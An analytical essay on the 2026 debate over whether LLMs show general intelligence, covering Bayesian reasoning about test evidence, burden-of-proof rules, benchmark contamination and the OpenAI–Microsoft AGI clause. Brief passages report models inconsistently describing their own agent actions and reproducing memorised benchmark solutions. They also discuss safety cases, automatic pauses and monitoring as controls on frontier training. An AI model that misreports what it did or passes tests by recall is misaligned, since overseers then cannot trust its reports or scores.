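Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that we can learn little from the outputs of LLMs about whether the underlying process can support judgement or the correction of errors, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did so with pictures they had never seen, but few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people.

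A 2025 study asked people and LLMs to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a firm judgement. The models tended to give confident ratings even when told that the evidence was uncertain. A study of medical models found a similar weakness. The models stayed accurate when the researchers removed key inputs, which suggests that they had not been using those inputs, and they became unstable after minor changes to the cases.

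These findings are a good reason to distrust a matching score, but they don't show that behaviour is poor evidence in general. The researchers discovered the difference between people and models by observing more behaviour, in cases chosen to distinguish two ways of reaching the same answer. Similarly, an experimenter who suspects that a pigeon lacks a general concept of a person can give it a harder task. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want robustness under novelty, which is also a kind of behaviour. Their position is therefore refutable, because a system that reliably handled a wide range of unfamiliar situations and adjusted its confidence to the evidence would meet their standard.

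Those who accept a wide range of intelligent behaviour as evidence of general intelligence would still have to say how wide the range must be. Legg and Hutter measured intelligence as a weighted average of performance over all environments. Kenny Easwaran, at Daily Nous, notes that their result holds only for one particular set of weights, and he doubts that any set is objectively correct. Majumdar found the same difficulty in the word "general".

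Not every difference from human performance counts against a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, so that their successes and failures don't follow human patterns. Overconfidence about weak evidence is a fault in any reasoner, but uneven ability is a fault only if general intelligence requires similar ability across domains. *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that human-level intelligence is a collection of interrelated abilities, and that the answer to Chen and colleagues' question is yes in one sense and no in another.

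### Knowing how the machine came about

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, agrees that people infer intelligence from behaviour. He treats this as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. He insists that the evidence must include everything we know about where the behaviour came from.

Maudlin gives the example of judging whether something in a grocery store was grown. A quick look is usually enough, but not for a shopper who knows that many people have spent a lot of time making imitation fruit and that some of it might be on the shelf. Similarly, what a speaker's answers show depends partly on whether the speaker is a human being with no phone to consult or the work of a large team of engineers. Maudlin denies that this is prejudice against machines or in favour of life on Earth. He would more readily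 credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than an engineered machine, because the alien would presumably have evolved much as we did.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers designed LLMs to produce the signs that people treat as evidence of thought. He calls it circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests.

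Maudlin and Salvaggio's argument is strong when a sign of intelligence is easy to imitate, as fluency is. Developers train models to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation sounds fluent whether or not the model is intelligent. Their argument is weaker for a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem, because training a model to write text that looks like a proof doesn't ensure that the proof is valid.

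Maudlin's principle also requires him to count as evidence what researchers learn about a model after engineers have built it. Cameron Buckner, also at Daily Nous, describes studies in which researchers alter the activity inside a model to check whether it is following a particular algorithm. Such studies could show whether a model works out its answers in a way that deserves to be called reasoning. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether sufficiently good results could ever persuade him by themselves, he said no. Only evidence about how a model produces its results could therefore change his mind, and he didn't say what that evidence would have to show.

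Vannacci, who argues from the known mechanism of LLMs, goes further than Maudlin. He denies that humans and LLMs are comparable black boxes, because people took their concept of intelligence from human minds and have no other explanation for human behaviour.

If neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of cells and chemicals, human behaviour would also have a known and sufficient mechanism, but nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Vannacci could answer that humans would still qualify because they are the original examples of intelligence. But then a known mechanism doesn't by itself rule out intelligence, and he needs another reason to exclude LLMs. His description of the mechanism is also incomplete. We can know that developers trained a model to predict the next token, or fragment of text, without knowing which internal procedures it learned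 in order to do so.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the idea of comparing explanations. He argues that we know the magicians Penn and Teller only simulate magic because of the kind of methods they use, not because we have weighed the evidence. In his view, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meaning, so better programming only makes the simulation more convincing. He also objects that Chen and colleagues' definition is too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal would include pyrite.

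The comparison with magicians assumes that we know which methods can produce the real thing, and we don't know that about intelligence. A reader of Feser's blog pointed out that people, too, learn language only through physical contact with the world and with other people's behaviour, and asked how they come to grasp meaning. Another asked whether Feser thinks there is any behaviour that computers can never achieve. A third replied that Feser's point doesn't depend on how good the simulation becomes. If so, no test could count against his view, and we have to judge it as a philosophical argument about what meaning is.

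### A machine that looks up every answer

Maudlin supports his position with a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block made famous in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block was arguing against the idea that conversational intelligence is just the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks.

Block imagines a machine in which programmers have stored every possible one-hour conversation where one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same after each new sentence, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge could type within the hour, but it would only be searching a list. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A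 Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Block's verdict that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, but he agrees with Chen and colleagues that a machine need not work as people do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and whose films we enjoyed, and then found that their minds worked very differently from ours, he argues, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent.

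The argument shows that good conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence. It has little bearing on how strongly good conversation supports intelligence in practice, because nobody could build the table of stored replies. If a judge could choose from only 100 remarks at each turn, a conversation in which the judge spoke 50 times could take 100^50, or 10^100, different courses, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. No existing system uses such a table, so a good performance cannot have come from one. An LLM has no room to store replies to most conversations, so it has to compute them.

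Maudlin thinks size is irrelevant. He says that once we know an unintelligent system could behave intelligently, how large it must be is an open question, and that LLMs prove it need not be larger than the visible universe. But LLMs prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

McDermott even doubts that the table must be unintelligent. Suppose scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could run it in advance on every possible hour of input and store the results, so no person would have to compose a reply. The table would then be a version of the program that ran faster but stopped working after an hour. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the program with thought cannot simply dismiss the table.

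Many people will still feel that the thinking took place when the program filled in the table, but even then an intelligent process would have produced the replies. A contributor at Leiter Reports similarly says that the people who wrote an LLM's training data are intelligent and the software that aggregates it is not. The question is then how much of the work the model does itself, and the best way to find out is to test it on material that those people never wrote.

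Block also describes a much simpler deception, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it. This is a practical reason, separate from the argument about impossible tables, to treat short, friendly conversations as weak evidence of intelligence.

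### The same exam for a person and a machine

Bayes' rule shows how the same result could support different conclusions. The figures here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that the odds that a candidate has general intelligence are 1 to 4 before an exam, and that a candidate who has it passes half the time. Consider a person who lacks general intelligence and has only a narrow talent or a good memory. Such a person would hardly ever pass, so let the probability be 0.001. After a pass:

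**1/4 × 0.5/0.001 = 125, or odds of 125 to 1**

Now consider a machine that lacks general intelligence but has trained on a vast amount of text, including many similar exams. It might pass with probability 0.1:

**1/4 × 0.5/0.1 = 1.25, or odds of 1.25 to 1**

Passing the same test makes it almost certain that the person has general intelligence, but only slightly more likely than not that the machine does. This is Maudlin's objection in numerical form. It also reflects a point by François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning tests. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason.

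New, secret problems make the machine's result more informative, because they lower its chance of passing without general intelligence.

| Candidate and exam | Chance of passing without general intelligence | Odds after a pass | Probability of general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, ordinary exam | 0.001 | 125 to 1 | 99% |
| Machine, ordinary exam | 0.1 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| Machine, new problems that yield to familiar methods | 0.02 | 6.25 to 1 | 86% |
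| Machine, new problems that need unfamiliar methods | 0.002 | 62.5 to 1 | 98% |

Unpublished problems can therefore remove most of the difference between the person and the machine, but only if both their wording and the methods they require are unfamiliar. Difficulty alone doesn't help, because if these problems were so hard that a general intelligence passed only 2 percent of the time, the odds of general intelligence after a pass would be 2.5 to 1 instead of 62.5 to 1.

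Open problems in mathematics are not always new in this sense. An early 2026 paper on AI-assisted solutions to Erdős problems, quoted by a contributor at Leiter Reports, reports that several results announced as new were already in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of the problems, apparently without its authors noticing. The 2026 paper adds that the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions it covers. A machine is more likely to solve problems like these without general intelligence than the word "open" suggests.

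Chen and colleagues say that how fast evidence accumulates depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose the odds that a machine is generally intelligent start at 1 to 4, and it passes three ordinary exams. If each pass is separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds rise to about 31 to 1. If one fact about the machine decides all three results, such as how much of the published material it has absorbed, the second and third passes add nothing and the odds stay at 1.25 to 1. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, which is a good reason to prefer three very different tests to three more exams.

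Failing the exam would be only weak evidence against general intelligence in either candidate, because half of all candidates with general intelligence fail it. The odds that the candidate has general intelligence would fall from 1:4 to about 1:8 for the person and 1:7 for the machine.

The example gives both candidates the same starting odds to isolate the effect of the exam. In real life, we are almost certain that an adult human has general intelligence before she says anything. If her starting odds are 1,000 to 1, a short conversation with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises them to 2,000 to 1. For a machine with starting odds of 1 to 4, the same conversation raises them to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent. Chen and colleagues are right that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs have provided. That need not be a double standard, because the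 conversation is only a small part of the evidence we have about people.

### Premises that later systems have overtaken

Several factual claims in this debate date from early 2026 or before. One contributor at Leiter Reports wrote that there was no evidence that LLMs could produce original proofs and no reason to expect any. Quattrociocchi and colleagues described correct proofs for isolated open problems, and cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. "Isolated" is no longer accurate after OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in October, even allowing for those that contained errors. It is still disputed whether the model recombined known techniques, and counting theorems won't resolve that dispute.

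Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that LLMs depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate the results and correct them. OpenAI says a single prompt was enough for almost all of its October results. If so, the model needed much less correction than Quattrociocchi and colleagues assumed. It still didn't formulate the tasks, since OpenAI chose the problems.

Besides training LLMs to predict likely text, developers now reward them for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, as a contributor at Leiter Reports explains. The idea that LLMs only predict likely text was therefore out of date before the debate began. This doesn't prove that the models understand anything, but sceptics who explain the models' behaviour by their training have to describe that training correctly.

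The economic evidence is also dated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 for the claim that the best systems could reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but we can't infer from those studies what a 2026 system can do. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, which is a forecast. In any case, Chen and colleagues deny that profitability is part of general intelligence, so slow adoption by firms would count against their view only if general intelligence were defined economically.

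The objection that models lack robustness has held up better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) notes that models now pass many behavioural tests associated with sophisticated human cognition, but small changes can still mislead them, and what they say is sometimes inconsistent with what they do as agents. Progress here has also been fast, for instance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games.

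Chen and colleagues' description of the models may also now understate what they have achieved. In February they wrote that LLMs had not made revolutionary discoveries. That judgement will need revising if OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up and if the main ideas were the model's own, which Buckmaster and Alpöge dispute.

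## How the burden of proof divides between the sides

OpenAI disagrees with Buckmaster and Alpöge about where the ideas in its Navier–Stokes proof came from, and outsiders do not have the records to decide. The outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. If OpenAI has it, its model gets no credit for the ideas until the company opens its records. Otherwise, the model keeps the credit until the two mathematicians show that OpenAI used their work.

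### Four rules for placing the burden

Many people put the burden of proof on whoever announces something new. This is practical, because an announcement takes a minute and checking it can take months. When Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, Bloom had to explain why that was wrong. But what counts as new depends on the date. The claim that a language model could prove an open conjecture would have been new in 2020, but by the end of 2026 the new claim would be that none could. The rule also lets people keep existing beliefs without proving them, including beliefs nobody ever tested.

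A second rule puts the burden on whoever departs from the best current evidence, however old or new the claim is. It works well when both sides agree on what the best evidence is. But Chen and colleagues think the best evidence about LLMs is their performance, while Vannacci thinks it is the mechanism that produces the performance, so each can say that the other is departing from the best evidence.

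Under a stricter rule, everyone who asserts something has to support it, and a denial counts as an assertion. Denials can be supported, although people sometimes object that nobody can prove a negative. Mathematicians have proved that there is no largest prime number, and an X-ray can show that an arm isn't broken. Someone who merely withholds judgement has much less to support. A sceptic who says "I haven't seen good evidence that this is an AGI" needs only to have looked at the evidence fairly, but one who says "this is not an AGI" needs evidence for that claim. Sceptics often defend the first statement and then argue as if they had established the second.

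The last rule puts the burden on the side whose error would do the most harm. Criminal courts require the prosecution to prove guilt partly because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one. The rule is hard to apply to claims about AGI because both errors are harmful. People who mistake mimicry for general intelligence may trust a machine with decisions it can't make, while dismissing a capable machine may leave them unprepared for what it does.

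The four rules often disagree about who has the burden:

| Claim | Novelty | Best evidence | Assertion | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI has arrived" | The speaker | Disputed | The speaker | Depends on what people would do if they believed it |
| "No machine will ever be an AGI" | The opponent, since the view is old | Disputed | The speaker | The speaker, if being unprepared is the worse error |
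| "This training run is safe" | The objector, if similar runs are routine | Depends on how earlier runs went | The speaker | The speaker |

The assertion rule, under which whoever makes a claim must support it, is the fairest for deciding what to believe because it doesn't favour whichever view people held first. How much more evidence each side needs then depends on the best evidence available now. If neither side has enough, a reader, unlike a court, can leave the question open. When someone has to act, the harm an error would do matters a great deal, though it has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

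### How a burden moves

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who studied burdens of proof in courts and everyday argument, drew on a legal distinction between two burdens. The burden of persuasion falls on one side at the start and stays there, while the burden of producing the next piece of evidence can move back and forth. Once a claimant has made a claim plausible, an opponent who offers nothing in reply loses the point.

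Suppose the model in the earlier test solves 12 of the 20 secret problems, when the pass mark was 8. The sceptic now has to respond. The burden returns to the company as soon as anyone asks a question it ought to be able to answer, such as who marked the answers. But an accusation that the markers cheated needs some evidence first, or else an opponent could block any claim by inventing suspicions. A sceptic who finds two of the problems in an old seminar handout has evidence that those problems were not secret, and the company must answer it. It can do so here, because the ten remaining solutions still exceed the pass mark.

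Walton also defended some arguments from ignorance, in which people conclude that something is false because nobody has found evidence for it. How good the argument is depends on how likely a search was to succeed. If a search would find the thing with probability d when it exists, and never reports it when it doesn't, then:

**odds that it exists after a failed search = odds before × (1 − d)**

Suppose a company calls a proof new, and there is an even chance that someone had already published it. If specialists spend months on a search that would find an earlier proof 80 percent of the time, and they find nothing, that chance falls to about 17 percent. If an employee spends an afternoon on a search that would succeed 10 percent of the time, and finds nothing, it falls only to about 47 percent. Likewise, repeated failures are strong evidence that models lack an ability if skilled people have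 tried hard to get them to succeed, but almost no evidence if nobody has.

What each kind of claimant owes follows from this.

| Claimant | What the claimant owes first | What obliges the other side to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says a system is an AGI | A definition, a named system and results across the whole range of the definition | Varied successes that retrieval or human help would not explain |
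| Says a system is not an AGI | The ability it lacks | Repeated failures under fair conditions |
| Forecasts AGI | A probability, a date and reasons | Evidence that the future will differ from the record so far |
| Says AGI is impossible | The class of machines, the ability and a reason why it must be out of reach | Premises that an opponent could accept without already agreeing |
| Says a research programme will lead to AGI | Intermediate results to expect | Results that arrive as predicted |

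### Do sceptics retreat before each success?

Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of naming something harder each time a machine does what they said machines couldn't do. Belkin, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that the topic is emotionally charged because it challenges human exceptionalism. That may explain why people want to reject a claim, but it doesn't show that their reasons are bad.

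The charge is fair only if the same person, or people defending the same theory, made both predictions. If one critic said in 2023 that models would never write proofs and another says in 2026 that they can't run a household, neither critic has changed position.

Even a sceptic who does change the test may have learned something. Take someone who believes that solving olympiad problems requires general intelligence. When a model solves them, either the model has general intelligence or the problems never required it, and the sceptic can't be sure which. Bayes' rule shows how much each belief should change. Suppose the sceptic starts with these illustrative figures:

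- a 5 percent chance that the model has general intelligence
- an 80 percent chance that the problems require it
- a 90 percent chance that the model solves them if it has general intelligence
- a 50 percent chance that it solves them without general intelligence, if the problems don't require it

After the model succeeds, the probability that it has general intelligence should rise from 5 to about 32 percent, and the probability that the problems require it should fall from 80 to about 26 percent. The sceptic may still reasonably think the model lacks general intelligence, but would be unreasonable to lower the second probability and leave the first at 5 percent.

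Suppose the sceptic then names another ability, again with 80 percent confidence that it requires general intelligence, and the model masters that too. The probability that the model has general intelligence rises to about 81 percent. If the sceptic had become less sure of judging what requires general intelligence, and was only 26 percent confident that the new ability does, the probability would end at about 53 percent. The sceptic could then better justify remaining undecided, but would have little basis for saying that the next ability will be decisive.

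### Telling a repaired test from a moved goalpost

Developers can have good reasons for abandoning a test. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe what happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that developers used to advertise new models. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on it. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in about 82 (59.4 percent). Some tests rejected correct solutions. The auditors also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

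Faulty tests lowered models' scores, while memorised solutions raised them. The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them, so it can't be read as the error rate of the whole set. Still, the revision was legitimate because other people could inspect the flawed tests, the flaws did not depend on anyone's opinion about AGI, and models could do well or badly on the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. It included non-public code, and leading models scored roughly 23 percent on it when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70 percent on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap.

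A revision is evasive when the person making it neither points to a flaw in the test that others can check nor makes a new prediction. For example, a sceptic might say after seeing the result that the test never measured real intelligence, without saying what would. To find out whether a revision is evasive, one can ask whether the person would have rejected the test if the result had gone the other way, and what result on the next test would change their mind. The same questions apply to a developer who calls a benchmark unfair only after a bad score.

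Sceptics can commit to a prediction in advance, as Gary Marcus did in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the ARC Prize, which runs the ARC reasoning tests, expected that even an AI able to solve unfamiliar puzzles would do so clumsily, by trial and error, and would remain less efficient than people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels in the newest test. The expectation was wrong, but it was specific enough for people to learn from its failure.

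### Landgrebe and Smith's case that AGI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith defend a limit claim about every possible machine. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a living organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Complex systems evolve and depend on context in ways that mathematics can model only partially and for limited purposes.
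3. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce the whole range of intelligent human behaviour.

They support the second step with ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5 percent per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a player who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5 percent per round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but the typical player has about 50 cents.

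A machine-learning system has a related problem. Developers adjust it until it makes few errors on past examples:

**average past error = (1/n) × the sum of the errors on n examples**

A model's average error on past cases reliably predicts its future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so the distributions will always differ and good results in training do not guarantee good performance later.

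The argument is weakest where it moves from "no guarantee" to "impossible". People also learn from a limited past and face a changing world without any guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and define intelligence as the brain's capacity to respond suitably to new situations without preparation. But then the brain is a physical system that can cope with a changing world, and they need to show why nobody could build another. Peters's gamble doesn't help them, because it is non-ergodic but easy to describe mathematically. They acknowledge that it is far simpler than real complex systems, which lack its regularity. Their argument therefore depends on intelligent behaviour having no usable patterns, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish that.

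Landgrebe and Smith answer two objections. The theoretical one starts from proofs that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply that such a proof doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligence is a fixed function. A stronger version relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. They reply that the principle is an unproved conjecture, and that a simulation would require knowing the initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

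This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the principle shows how to build an AGI. It is a weaker argument that AGI is impossible, because engineers might build a capable machine without copying a brain particle by particle, just as evolution produced brains without a model of one. Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one of the many courses a brain could take. But a human being also follows only one, and a machine that behaved like some possible person would surely count as an AGI.

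The other objection is that benchmark scores already show general abilities. They reply that models have seen test questions, that developers select their best results, and that scores become less informative once developers aim for them, citing the audit of SWE-bench Verified and similar evidence. They say broken benchmarks weaken the case that machines have general intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible. They also accept that models continue to improve on tests that resist memorisation, though more modestly.

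Building an AGI would refute them, but they also make a prediction that could count against them sooner. They expect machines to fail when tested on constantly renewed material that developers can't train on or optimise for, because the machines won't be able to handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long request to a chatbot is a sequence of words that no one has written before. They must mean a deeper kind of novelty, which they would need to define before a test.

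Elsewhere in the paper they say they are confident that nobody can design a test that detects reliable performance under changing conditions without developers learning to optimise for it. If so, they can dismiss any machine's success by saying that its developers had optimised for the test. They could avoid this by agreeing with an opponent on a series of secret tasks, each used once, and on how many successes would count against their claim. They have met part of the burden of proof for claiming a limit, by giving an argument that others can examine, but until they agree to such terms, opponents won't know what evidence would satisfy them.

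### The burden as a starting probability

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the burden of proof in terms of probability. He was defending forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a radically different future, which many people found too wild to take seriously. He suggested that this reaction usually rests on some simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. Someone who says their start-up will be the next Google, for example, has to explain why it differs from the huge number of start-ups that were not. The simple view gives a starting probability, and the burden is the evidence needed to raise it to the claimant's figure.

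One of his organisation's reports estimated a starting probability for AGI from little more than how long people had tried to build it and how much effort they had spent. A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows the idea. If people have failed every year for n years, the chance that they succeed within the next m years is:

**m / (n + m + 1)**

Under Laplace's rule, 65 years of failure since researchers founded the field in 1956 gives about a 19 percent chance of success in the next 15 years. After 2,000 years of failure, the chance would be less than 1 percent. The report assumed a lower initial chance of success than Laplace's rule does, and so got lower figures. Karnofsky's own estimates were higher, and the difference shows how strong his other evidence had to be.

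| AGI or transformative AI by | Starting probability in the report | Karnofsky's probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | about 67% | 8 |

The comparison is rough, because transformative AI might arrive without AGI. But a ratio of 7 or 8 is a modest requirement, and a few independent pieces of evidence could meet it.

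Karnofsky also gave a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in human history, a claim with a much heavier burden of proof. Even after allowing for how unusual recent centuries have been, he put the starting probability at about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 15 percent takes evidence about 176 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. People can therefore accept his forecast of transformative AI and still consistently reject the larger claim.

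It is hard to choose a starting probability for forecasts that machine intelligence will transform the world. One reader suggested grouping them with the forecasts of religious movements that expected such a transformation and were always wrong. Karnofsky distrusted comparisons this broad because they would also mislead people who really did live just before a great change. But a low starting probability would not mislead them if they let evidence raise it. The main danger is choosing a comparison because it gives the answer one wanted, so it is better to try several.

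The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, adds little to this. If "extraordinary" means initially improbable, the slogan restates Bayes' rule without the numbers. If it means strange or important, the slogan is misleading, because neither quality makes a claim less likely. The evidence doesn't have to be extraordinary either, since three independent findings that each have a likelihood ratio of 6 give a combined ratio of 216. Sceptics who quote the slogan are also making a strong claim if they say "no machine will ever do this", because that covers every machine anyone could ever build.

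### Believing that a system is safe and acting on it

How much evidence someone needs in order to act depends on the consequences. Suppose pausing a training run costs C, and continuing it would cause an accident costing L with probability p. If cost is all that matters, the developer should pause when:

**p > C / L**

If a pause costs $20 million and an accident would cost $2 billion, the developer should pause whenever the chance of an accident is above 1 percent. Someone who is 97 percent sure the run is safe can therefore believe it is safe and still pause it.

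OpenAI proposed a rule of this kind on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under the proposal, developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI hopes that this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and that safety-critical industries have long used them.

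OpenAI's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. The lack of a good argument for a training run's safety is enough to stop it, even if nobody has shown that the run is dangerous. Several senior leaders would review the safety argument, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time.

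But the reviewers in this scheme work for the company that wants to train the model, and a veto is worth less if using it could harm the reviewer's career. OpenAI also calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the plan would be enough but thought that carrying it out in full would greatly improve on current practice.

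OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and in November it called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued that common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind its rivals.

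If the burden of proof depends on how much harm an error could cause, anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can make L so large that no safety case would suffice. The probability p still has to come from evidence, and delay has drawbacks too. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping people find treatments for diseases. A developer can make a safety case without settling whether its model is an AGI, because the case depends on what the model might do and whether anyone could stop it.

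### Who could declare AGI under the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

For several years, large sums depended on who had to prove that AGI existed. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in exchange for rights to its technology, and would lose those rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

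At first, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The company that stood to gain from the declaration therefore also judged whether it was true. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a definition of AGI based on $100 billion in profits.

In October 2025 they separated the claimant from the judge. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that it made. The agreement explicitly tied two things to the panel's verdict:

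- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models developed after AGI.

The new procedure put the burden of proof on OpenAI and gave the decision to a panel of outsiders. But the announcement left out who would be on the panel and what definition and standard of proof they would use. A panel that required a model to do most paid jobs and one that accepted Chen and colleagues' definition could have reached opposite verdicts on the same model.

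The companies replaced the arrangement six months later. The amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's revenue payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause had ended. OpenAI didn't say so directly in the announcement, but its president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement.

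Fixed dates are much easier to apply than a definition of AGI, and they remove one financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI and for Microsoft to dispute it. With fixed dates, OpenAI also no longer has to prove such a claim to a panel. 虎嗅网 reports that at a press briefing on 3 September 2026, Brockman welcomed journalists to the age of AGI. When one asked whether this was an official declaration, he said the term had become more of a concept about the company's mission and spirit. About a week earlier, Altman had said OpenAI was not quite there.

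## What tests available today can settle

Brockman was talking about GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released that day. People who thought it was an AGI relied heavily on one test score, so their argument is a good example for working out how much a score can establish.

### What Brockman and Huang said about GPT-6 Astra

Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He was partly forecasting what others would conclude, and no test in September could contradict that forecast. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*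 notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports test results instead, including 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

Huang went further on 6 September, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. In March he had at least been answering a question about an AI that could build a billion-dollar company. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that this time he gave neither a definition nor further evidence. He also had a commercial interest. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. This interest is a good reason to check his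 claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

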